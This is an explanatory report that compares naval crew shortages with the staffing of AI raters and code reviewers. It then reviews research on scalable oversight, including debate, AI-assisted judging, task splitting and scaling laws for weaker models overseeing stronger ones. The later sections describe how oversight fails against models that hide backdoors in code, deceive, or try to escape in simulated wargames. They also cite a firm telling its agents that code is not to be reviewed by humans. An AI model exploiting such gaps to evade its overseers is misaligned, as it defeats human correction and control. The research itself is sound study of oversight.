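The extra sailors did not solve the problem. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) reports that the crews averaged about six hours of sleep a day, which was below the Navy standard of eight and no more than earlier studies had found with crews of 40. Navy officials pointed out that sailors may choose free time over sleep, but crew members said they slept much less when major equipment broke down.

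The ten newcomers had joined too late for LCS training, and some had little experience at sea, so more experienced sailors had to teach them during the deployment. Like the Reaper's instructors, these sailors were also needed for the work itself. But the late arrivals were only part of the difficulty, because more than half of the qualification training and instruction at sea went to the original crew.

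Unreliable equipment also added work. According to MarineLink's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews*, some of the automation meant to reduce the workload did not perform as expected on the first ship, and the Navy fixed some of it on later ships.

The crew managed by borrowing sailors from the surface-warfare team to stand watches and maintain engines. These sailors could do so because their team included engineers for its small boats, but the anti-submarine team had none. Between two and six contractors also sailed with the ship at various times. Members of the engineering department told GAO that the ship would not have got under way without them.

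Meanwhile, the Navy was analysing how many people the ship needed. The analysis assumed that the core crew and the mission team worked separately, and it left out the contractors' help. The Navy could therefore have approved a crew size that had worked only because other people were doing some of the crew's work.

Sending maintenance ashore still left the crew with some of the work. Freedom returned to port every 25 days for five days of maintenance by about 30 contractors, and every 120 days for two weeks of work by 60 to 70. Sailors often had to teach new contractors and repair what inexperienced ones broke. Most of the combat-systems spaces were sensitive, so a sailor had to stay and watch even while a contractor changed batteries. Estimates of the shore staff needed to support the programme rose from 271 in 2011 to 862.

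The ship was under way for only 35% of its time in the region, partly because of its maintenance schedule and partly because of mechanical failures.

The Navy did successfully exchange one crew for another overseas, and the ship helped with typhoon relief in the Philippines and took part in exercises, which freed larger warships for other duties. Sensors also monitored air compressors that had often failed in the past, so the Navy could replace them before they broke. The compressors had no significant failures during the deployment. This automation reduced the crew's work without requiring sailors to learn another trade.

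The financial savings were doubtful. GAO calculated that an LCS would cost nearly as much per year as larger ships with bigger crews, or possibly more. The Department of Defense objected that the figures for those older ships were too low because they omitted some costs, such as software maintenance. But the LCS estimate was probably too low as well, since the Navy had calculated a 90% chance that the ships themselves would cost more than assumed.

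### When nobody is spare

Generalists can cover for each other. Two sailors who each know the same two trades give the ship a backup in both without extra people. This helps when the two trades are needed at different times. During an emergency, however, both sailors may already be busy, and if one is ill, the ship is short a qualified person in both trades.

Suppose a ship depends on ten skills, and each sailor is unavailable 5% of the time. If only one person has each skill, the chance that all ten skills are available is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If two different people have each skill, it is about 98%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats absences as independent. Exhaustion can affect a whole crew at once, so the real benefit of a second person may be smaller.

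Extra crew members also give new sailors room to learn and make mistakes. On a conventional ship, someone supervises new sailors and can catch their errors, but sailors on an LCS were expected to do the job correctly from the first day. Freedom's sailors spent an average of about an hour a day on training, but the Navy's planned workday included no time for it, so they took the time from rest or other duties.

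The Navy had more crews than ships, so it could replace a sick sailor with a similarly trained one from a crew ashore. But someone ashore could not help with a breakdown at sea.

An older statistical study gives some idea of how much a crew shortage can matter. Beland and Quester (1991), as reported in RAND's 2005 review by Kavanagh, studied three classes of conventional warship on deployments between 1981 and 1986 and estimated the share of time a ship was free of failures serious enough to degrade its mission. The table compares ships one standard deviation above and below the average on two measures.

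| Ship class | Manning above average | Manning below average | Fewer new sailors | More new sailors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox | 76.4% | 64.1% | 74.4% | 66.2% |
| Spruance | 82.5% | 54.5% | 76.3% | 62.8% |
| Adams | 63.2% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 45.7% |

On these estimates, a poorly manned Spruance-class ship spent about 46% of its time with a serious failure, compared with 18% for a well-manned one. The manning measure combines the number of sailors with their experience, so it doesn't separate their effects. But ships with more sailors who had been in the Navy for less than a year also had more failures. Both results suggest that filling every post with beginners would not be enough.

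The study covers ships whose crews were smaller or less experienced than required, so it does not show that a ship designed for a small crew must break down more often. If automation removes the work, the ship needs fewer sailors and may not have a shortage, but on Freedom much of the work remained.

### Two crews for each ship

In early 2016, engine problems ended one LCS's deployment and stopped another from reaching its home port. The head of the Navy ordered a 60-day review. According to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022), the Navy blamed the LCS's series of engineering failures on crew training, ship design and construction quality.

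The review replaced a model in which three crews shared two ships and core crews were separate from mission teams. Each deploying ship would instead have two 70-person crews, Blue and Gold, which would take turns every four to five months. Each crew would combine the core crew with the mission team and concentrate on one type of mission. The Navy also planned to reserve one ship in each group of four for training, so that crews ashore could practise while their own ship was deployed.

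These changes restored some of the specialisation and practice that the original plan had given up, but they also required more people. Two crews of 70 add up to 140 trained sailors for each deploying ship, not counting those who look after the aircraft. That is not far below the 170 or so on a frigate. In return, the ship can stay deployed while one crew rests and trains. Navy officials told GAO that the crews felt more responsible for their ship and that maintenance had more continuity.

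Maintenance remained difficult. The Navy wanted its own teams to take over some of the contractors' work, but it had not decided which tasks they would do or how they would get the technical data. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2021) found that the LCS still had smaller crews and relied more on contractors than any other Navy ship. More crew training would not have helped in one case described in Defense News' *Cannibalized parts, systems that sailors can't fix* (2021). The manufacturer of a broken part had no procedure for repairing it, so the Navy took a working one from another LCS.

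The estimated cost of operating and supporting 35 of the ships rose from $38 billion in 2011 to more than $60 billion by December 2018, after adjusting for inflation.

### Crew cuts across the fleet

Starting in 2001, the Navy also reduced crews on its existing ships, under a policy called optimal manning. These ships had not been designed for such small crews. In 2010 the Navy concluded that the policy had made ships less ready for duty, and it began to restore the posts.

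GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that higher maintenance costs had offset the savings on personnel, and that maintenance backlogs had grown. However, GAO did not separate the effect of smaller crews from that of longer deployments and other causes. Costs for most types of ship kept rising after the Navy had partly restored their crews, which could be the delayed result of neglected maintenance or could mean that crew size was never the main cause.

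In the summer of 2017, the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain were in separate collisions that killed 17 sailors. The Navy said overwork, fatigue and poor training contributed to the collisions. It later revised its workload calculations and added 32 sailors, about 10%, to the required crew of its main class of destroyer.

But raising a requirement does not mean the Navy has the sailors to meet it. The first two rows below come from monthly data in GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), which covers enlisted crews on most types of surface warship but not the LCS. The last row is derived from the first two.

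| Enlisted posts | October 2016 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Required posts with funding | 94% | 91% |
| Required posts filled | 92% | 85% |
| Funded posts filled | 98% | 93% |

Until early 2021, the Navy measured crew shortfalls against the number of positions it had funded. By that measure, the shortfall in September 2020 was 7%, but ships had 15% fewer enlisted sailors than the Navy's workload studies required.

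Lack of sleep was also common on ships with conventional crews. In 2020 GAO surveyed officers who had recently supervised navigation, combat systems or propulsion at sea. It estimated that 67% of them slept five hours or less a day, and only 14% got the recommended seven. These estimates rest on 143 responses, but a much larger Navy survey found a similar average of 5.4 hours. About 61% of the officers said that a shortage of crew moderately or greatly hampered efforts to manage fatigue, and 58% said the same of a shortage of qualified people. Tired people are worse at staying vigilant and making complex decisions, and supervising automated equipment depends on both.

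GAO's monthly figures on how well the Navy was filling its posts end in September 2020, so they don't cover 2025 or 2026. The Navy projected that its need for personnel would grow until fiscal 2033, based on a planned fleet of 355 ships. In December 2022 it began accepting more recruits from AFQT category IV, which could help fill junior posts, but those recruits would take years to become the experienced sailors that a small crew needs.

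## Who rates and reviews AI output, and how their qualifications have risen

AI companies rarely publish the kind of staffing figures the armed forces do, so the evidence about the people who judge their models' work is less direct. It comes mostly from pay, tests given to models, and records of who checked work before it was used.

Raters judge a model's answers during training, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones raters scored highly. Test writers create questions with known answers, which developers use to measure what a model can do. Reviewers check work done by models already in use, such as a change to a company's software. Reviewing is the closest of these jobs to supervisory control, because a reviewer can stop a particular piece of work. A rater's mistake can spread further than a reviewer's, since the model may learn from it.

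### From labelling pictures to writing professional standards

The earliest work required little training. Labellers told a computer whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, a task that the head of one AI training company, quoted by Fast Company Middle East, calls "commodity labeling". Training chatbots required people who could write. Thousands of workers at companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI wrote things a helpful assistant might say and scored the model's best replies, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine.

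According to the investigation, developers then turned to specialists because models trained on such scores sounded clever but were not reliable enough for much real work. Programming was an exception, since a computer can run code and check whether it works, which lets a model learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what good work in their field must contain.

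One of these professionals, a copywriter whom the investigation calls Katya, joined several hundred people on a project run by Mercor, a company that sells training data. They wrote requests that a user might make, composed an ideal answer to each, and listed everything that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Mercor cancelled the project within days of her joining. Her next job was to score chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, so the older kind of rating still exists.

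The two kinds of work pay very differently. HireArt, a hiring firm, compiled US rates for 2025 from more than 150 sources, including job advertisements and a survey of workers. Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing* gives the results:

| Type of rater | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Generalist | $12.50 to $15.50 |
| Engineering or law | $80 to more than $150 |
| Medicine | $60 to more than $180 |

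By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Few people can be working full-time at that rate. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star. That averages about $930 a week each, which a contractor would earn in about 12 hours at $80 an hour, or in 40 hours at about $23 an hour.

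Qualified raters can be well paid without being scarce, since a lawyer's rate, for example, partly reflects what clients would pay for the same hour. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who rate in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who face a very hard job market. Developers have evidently found many qualified people with time to spare.

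AI developers are in an easier position than the Air Force, which had to train its own sensor operators and then lost some of them to contractors. Developers hire experts whom hospitals, law firms and universities have already paid to train. But Longreads points out that a rating job lasts only until the model can imitate the work, while a person needs years to develop the expertise. A developer whose models have learned all that today's specialists can teach will need people with rarer knowledge, and higher pay cannot produce such people quickly.

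### What it takes to judge a hard answer

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was an early measure of who can judge a difficult answer. Specialists wrote the questions in 2023 so that a web search would not be enough. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour on average. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% after adjusting for flaws identified in retrospect.

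Each question had four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If people guess whenever they do not know, then

score = share known + ¼ × (1 − share known)

On this assumption, the outsiders knew the answer to about 12% of the questions and the specialists to about 53%. The outsiders were able people, so they presumably did worse because they lacked training in the subject. An employer could not use a general aptitude test such as the AFQT to find someone to check a model's chemistry. Even the specialists missed a third of the questions, so a single expert is a poor final authority.

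A harder subset, GPQA Diamond, contains only the 198 questions that both checking experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Because this selection builds in a gap between experts and outsiders, only the full set is fair evidence of the gap's size. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, and later models have done far better.

Test writers then needed harder questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited nearly a thousand specialists to write them for *Humanity's Last Exam*, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The best model scored about 8% in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Fable 5.2 used tools, so the comparison is not exact, but tools alone would not explain a change of this size.

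Marking the exam takes no expertise once there is a reliable answer key, because a second model compares each final answer with the key. Checking that the key is right is harder. Each question needs a specialist in its own narrow field, and the whole exam needs hundreds of them.

### When the experts' answer key is wrong

The answer keys for Humanity's Last Exam contained many errors. The exam's organisers did not require reviewers to verify a question writer's full reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and with 18% in biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for research, found that published literature contradicted the answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology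 answers are wrong*.

The way the organisers chose questions probably made this worse. They passed a question on to human reviewers only if leading models had failed it. A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit. Its researchers work at Alibaba, which develops AI models. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several models attempted every question eight times, and in-house experts then weighed all the evidence. If a question looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections.

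| Outcome | Questions | Share of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as written | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then approved | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some revisions in the middle row may concern only the wording of the question or the explanation, so the row is not a count of wrong answers. The last row is more worrying for anyone hiring markers, because the auditors still could not establish the validity of more than a quarter of the questions. They labelled each of these with the kind of specialist who might settle it.

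Correcting wrong questions or answer keys raised the models' accuracy on the affected items by 30 to 40 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from clearer wording, but its size suggests that the models had often been right when the key marked them wrong. Zhai and colleagues found that a model's confidence was a useful sign of a faulty question.

These errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 15.4% of the keys are wrong and that a model never reproduces a wrong one. A model that scores 8% disagrees with the key on 92% of the questions, and faulty keys account for about a sixth of those disagreements (15.4 ÷ 92). A marker who sides with the key will usually be right. A model that scores 74.2% disagrees on only 25.8% of the questions, and faulty keys account for about 60% of those disagreements. The marker would then do better to side with the model, or to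 spend a day finding out which answer is right. The real proportion is probably lower, because models sometimes repeat a specialist's mistake and the exam's makers have since issued a refined version. Even so, marking answers to the same questions has clearly become harder.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The amount of work to review in software has grown very quickly. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5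 times.

The company managed this mostly by handing review to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People went on reviewing carefully at about the same rate as before, with the typical reviewer commenting on about three pull requests a month. The percentages fell because the number of pull requests grew faster than the number of reviewers. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number that drew written comments from a person rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Nearly all the additional pull requests were approved without comment or left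 to machines.

The share of changes that were later reverted, or undid, did not rise, and developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, and the AI reviewers caught what mattered. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Their measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, which may take years to appear. The setting was also favourable, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. The gain in output was small and uncertain in the company's older code.

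When people did review AI-written changes, the work was somewhat heavier. These changes drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to be merged into the company's code after the first human review. He and colleagues also cite research in which the ability to evaluate and debug AI output was concentrated among experienced developers. If that is generally true, a company that adds 50% more reviewers will get less than 50% more useful review.

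Other companies show the same pressure to a lesser degree. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. A second person formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and this rate barely changed from early 2024 onwards. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a small number of very productive people probably caused it. For people the paper classes as "fleet operators" of AI tools, the rate fell below 30%. Before such tools existed, it was about 50%, already lower than for other people.

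AI review has not clearly reduced the burden on human reviewers. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers thought AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with reviews than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and the teams with the most code to review may have adopted AI review first. The paper also warns that fatigue can lead reviewers to skim or skip reviews.

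### Checking AI-generated ideas in science

A similar change may follow in research. If AI speeds up early stages such as proposing hypotheses, the bottleneck can move to testing and checking them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders. It also argues that peer review needs new approaches to keep functioning.

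The list of untested hypotheses could grow even if there were enough qualified reviewers, because testing an idea in biology may require a laboratory, a budget and several months.

A very small experiment, described in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), bears more directly on human judgement. Three teams worked against the clock, and all of them complained that AI produced material faster than they could assess it together. Of 33 logged interactions with AI, they accepted one and recorded no verdict on 27, though they may have reached verdicts on some of those without having time to write them down. Two teams used AI less or stopped using it when they reached important decisions, which is at least a simple remedy.

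### Work that machines can check

Many tasks need far fewer judges than these examples suggest. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), this greatly reduces the work of validation, so formal fields should speed up first. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but this is usually much less work than checking a long proof. Software tests do something similar for code, though a program can pass them all and still fail in a case nobody thought to test.

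Models also do much of the rating. A model grades answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and AI reviewed more pull requests than people did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Rubrics let models rate answers in medicine and law too. A doctor may take several hours to write a rubric, but a model can then use it to score thousands of answers. As a result, AI developers need fewer people, but those who remain need higher qualifications, much as accounting software left clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Each specialist's errors also become more harmful, because nobody looks at most of the individual answers.

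How far an organisation can do without qualified reviewers depends on what it has to check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports that one software company, StrongDM, already instructs its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". This can replace reviewers only if automated tests catch the failures that matter, and it takes an experienced engineer to judge whether they do. No program can run a treatment plan or a legal opinion to see whether it works, so there may be no good substitute for a specialist in those fields, unless AI assistance can help a less qualified person judge the output.

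## Debate and AI assistance: can less expert people judge more expert systems?

A developer that cannot hire enough specialists to judge its models' work can try to make the judging easier. Scalable oversight aims to do this by having AI help people judge the work of AI. If it works, judges would need less training and experience, and perhaps less aptitude. Developers could then recruit from a much larger pool than the doctors and lawyers who now write rubrics.

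*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes sandwiching, an arrangement researchers often use to test such methods. The model sits between a non-expert, who supervises it using the method, and an expert, who evaluates the result. To be useful, a method has to make people more accurate than they are without help. It also has to make them more accurate than the AI alone, because otherwise the employer could accept the AI's answer without paying a supervisor.

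### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. The organisers choose a question with two possible answers.
2. They assign one answer to each of two equally capable models.
3. Each model argues for its answer, reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.

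A developer can also use the verdicts in training, by rewarding the model that wins.

Debate relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Suppose two models disagree about whether a drug is safe for people with kidney disease. The model with the false answer has to misdescribe a trial or leave one out, and its opponent can point to that trial. The judge then has to check only one disputed detail and doesn't need to know the rest of the research. But the assumption can fail if the false argument is simple and the rebuttal is technical, or if the judge favours whichever side writes more.

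Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Experiments up to 2024 had mixed results, according to the review in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates about a long text did not help judges in 2022. Later debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

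### Lay judges in debates

Two newer experiments used ordinary people as judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people recruited online whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and made sure that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

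| Experiment | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both experiments, while a single adviser did not and could do harm. In the COVID-19 experiment, when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of the judges who had started with the right one still had it at the end.

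The 16-point improvement in the newer experiment is less impressive than it looks. Every question had two options, so guessing would score 50%, and the debate group started almost nine points below that. Answering at random would have raised their score by that much, so less than half of the improvement was beyond what guessing would achieve. Both experiments also compared lay judges with themselves rather than with experts, so they do not show that debate can replace an expert.

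Accuracy was highest when several judges voted on the answers after a debate, while a group discussion after the debate did not improve it. An employer could also keep only the verdicts that judges felt sure about. Carro and colleagues found that verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. However, only 28% of verdicts were that confident, so the employer would pay for nearly four judgements for each one it kept. Each claim in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes to judge. Debate may therefore allow employers to use less expert judges but require them to hire more.

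### Do abler judges do better?

There is little evidence on whether less expert people can judge more expert systems. The best comes from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which asked 192 people four questions each about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right.

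Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% with the chatbot's help, but the chatbot alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always copying it. Offering some of them a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference. Afterwards, everyone took tests of numeracy and reasoning. Numeracy had a correlation of 0.25 with accuracy, which means it accounted for about 6% of the variation between people. The correlation for syllogisms was 0.15, and two other reasoning tests showed no significant link.

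This could mean that general ability matters less here than it did for Patriot operators, but four questions are a crude measure of judgement, since one lucky guess adds 25 percentage points to a person's score. Such errors make the correlation look weaker than it is, so the true effect of ability could be considerably larger. The experiment also tested general reasoning, not knowledge of law or medicine, and that knowledge may matter more.

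Experiments with AI judges suggest that the best format depends on the judge's ability. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of each trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% but made two stronger judges slightly worse, perhaps because they could learn from the conflict. Debate can even hurt a weak judge. One small model that Carro and colleagues tested saw its score fall from 72% to 48% after reading debates. Judges apparently need some ability to benefit from two skilled advocates, but nobody has established how much a person needs.

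### Google DeepMind's division of labour

An alternative to debate is to have an AI write a critique of possible flaws in a piece of work. An early system that did this, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites this result and reports a more successful approach. The idea is that people and AI make different mistakes, so an organisation should give each the cases it judges better.

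The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. More careful human raters had already established the right answers. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. The other human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and had no particular background in fact-checking.

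The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI scored only 60.5% and the human vote scored 71.3%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The human vote was right on about 30 more of the 280 sentences than the AI was, which accounts for the gain of 1.6 percentage points across all 1,918 sentences.

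The team then tried nine kinds of help for people rating the difficult sentences, with different raters for each. The versions differed in whether raters saw the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. One version showed two complete analyses supporting opposite verdicts, like a one-round debate.

Raters who saw the most AI output (the quotations, the reasoning and the verdict) did not benefit the most. They scored as high as 86% when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for raters with no help, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. The losses reflect automation bias, which Hawley's team had also blamed for the Patriot shootdowns. The two opposing analyses neither helped nor hurt, and raters may have ignored them.

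The only help that clearly raised raters' accuracy was search results with selected quotations and no verdict. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and was no worse when the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). With a larger group of raters, this version brought the accuracy of the majority vote on the difficult sentences to 84.5% and that of the whole system to 91.3%.

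For staffing, the most striking result is that people had to examine only 15% of the sentences. But the AI's overall figures imply that it got about 125 of the other 1,638 wrong, even though it was confident about them, while the assisted raters got about 43 of their 280 wrong. Roughly three-quarters of the remaining errors were therefore in sentences that no rater looked at, and better raters could not have caught them unless the company also paid people to check the AI's confident answers.

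### Practice made the help unnecessary

The benefit of assistance did not last. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full analysis with its confidence made raters significantly less accurate.

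Combining unassisted, practised raters with the AI gave 90.3%, close to the 91.3% that less practised raters had reached with help. The figures come from different rounds with different numbers of ratings per sentence, so the one-point gap means little. Still, the results suggest that assistance and experience can partly substitute for each other. A developer with constant rater turnover might benefit from showing raters the evidence, while one that keeps its raters may get similar results without it.

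### Harder tasks, and fewer corrections

Fact-checking suits this approach because a search can find evidence that a layperson understands. Two follow-up projects covered a wider range of tasks and were much less successful.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people and an AI on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and deception in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The AI alone scored 68.9%, and dividing the questions between the AI and people by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

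The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was unsure. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But accuracy rose by 17 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points when it was wrong. People were mostly adopting the AI's correct answers, which an employer could have gotten from the AI alone.

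Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for improvement from combining human and AI judgements, but could not achieve it. They collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including questions about whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. Panels of three lay raters scored 62.5%, close to the AI's 65.3%, and the two often made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would have scored 78%. The researchers tried 260 ways of estimating confidence and matching people with models, but on average even the best rule for choosing between the two answers scored slightly below the better source alone.

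Human judgements were less useful as a check when raters had assistance. Raters were right on 36.7% of the items that the AI got wrong when they had no help, and on 20.6% when they saw three possible answers with reasons. Across the whole collection, people could have corrected about 500 AI errors without help and about 280 with it, even though their overall accuracy hardly differed. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, raters missed 10% without help and 19% with it. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups of raters and did not establish that the assistance caused the differences.

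Neither follow-up tested the version that had worked best at Google DeepMind, which showed raters evidence without a verdict. The follow-ups are a strong reason to be cautious about showing raters the AI's answers, but a weaker reason to give up on assistance altogether.

### Splitting a task into parts

A third method breaks a difficult judgement into easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, in which a developer combines answers to easier subquestions and uses the result to train a model on the hard question. Someone who cannot judge a whole financial report might still check whether a particular figure matches the accounts, and several such people could cover the report between them.

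Splitting a question between an AI and people works when the parts are separate. Xu and colleagues had an AI split each question, answer the parts it was confident about and leave the rest to people. On questions where the AI was unsure, human accuracy rose by 25 points for long reading passages and 18 points for Humanity's Last Exam, but did not rise for detecting deception. The AI tended to divide a conversation by subject, but a lie may be apparent only from how the statements fit together.

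The AI can also leave people too little to do. In one set of questions that Shi and colleagues used, it had already answered 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers and were back to monitoring the AI instead of dividing the work with it as intended.

Zhou and colleagues split the task before the work begins. Their system turns a vague request for a website into a series of small choices, and the user selects or ranks options or answers "don't know". The system then writes a detailed specification. With one model, the specification met 55% of the user's underlying requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation, which is the paper's headline relative improvement of 54%. A specification written without asking the user anything met 46%, so the relative gain from asking was about 19%. A model played the user in most tests, and real customers may be less patient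 or less consistent.

When a task is split into parts, some parts may be as hard to judge as the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers. Experts could reasonably disagree about that, and a mistake could invalidate any conclusion that depends on it. In such cases, splitting the task would reduce the number of expert judgements needed but not the expertise they require.

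### Scaling laws for oversight by models

If people cannot keep up, developers could use a trusted weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Once they trust the stronger model, it could supervise the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this would succeed. All the overseers in its experiments were models, so the results don't directly show how well human judges would do.

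The researchers treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent trying to evade it. They measured each player's skill with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If the guard's rating in the game is G and the opponent's is H, then

probability that the guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

A guard has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal rating, and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. These ratings measure skill at one game, which may rise quickly or slowly with an AI system's general ability. The researchers modeled skill as flat until a player has enough general ability to understand the game, then rising in a straight line until more ability no longer helps. They measured general ability with a separate Elo rating, based on people's preferences between chatbots.

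They then calculated the success rate with the best number of intermediate supervisors when the final opponent is 400 points above the first guard in general ability. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each would both succeed only 64% of the time.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
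| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find deliberately hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% win rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would win half the time. A random player would almost never win the other games, so the table, in which debate scores far higher, is not a fair ranking of methods.

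More encouragingly, on one set of questions, better judges won more often but better debaters did not. If the same held for people, developers would benefit from selecting able judges but would not need to keep finding abler ones as the debaters improved. On another set of questions, however, the judge's ability made little difference. The games were also simplified, and the models acted as adversaries only because they were instructed to.

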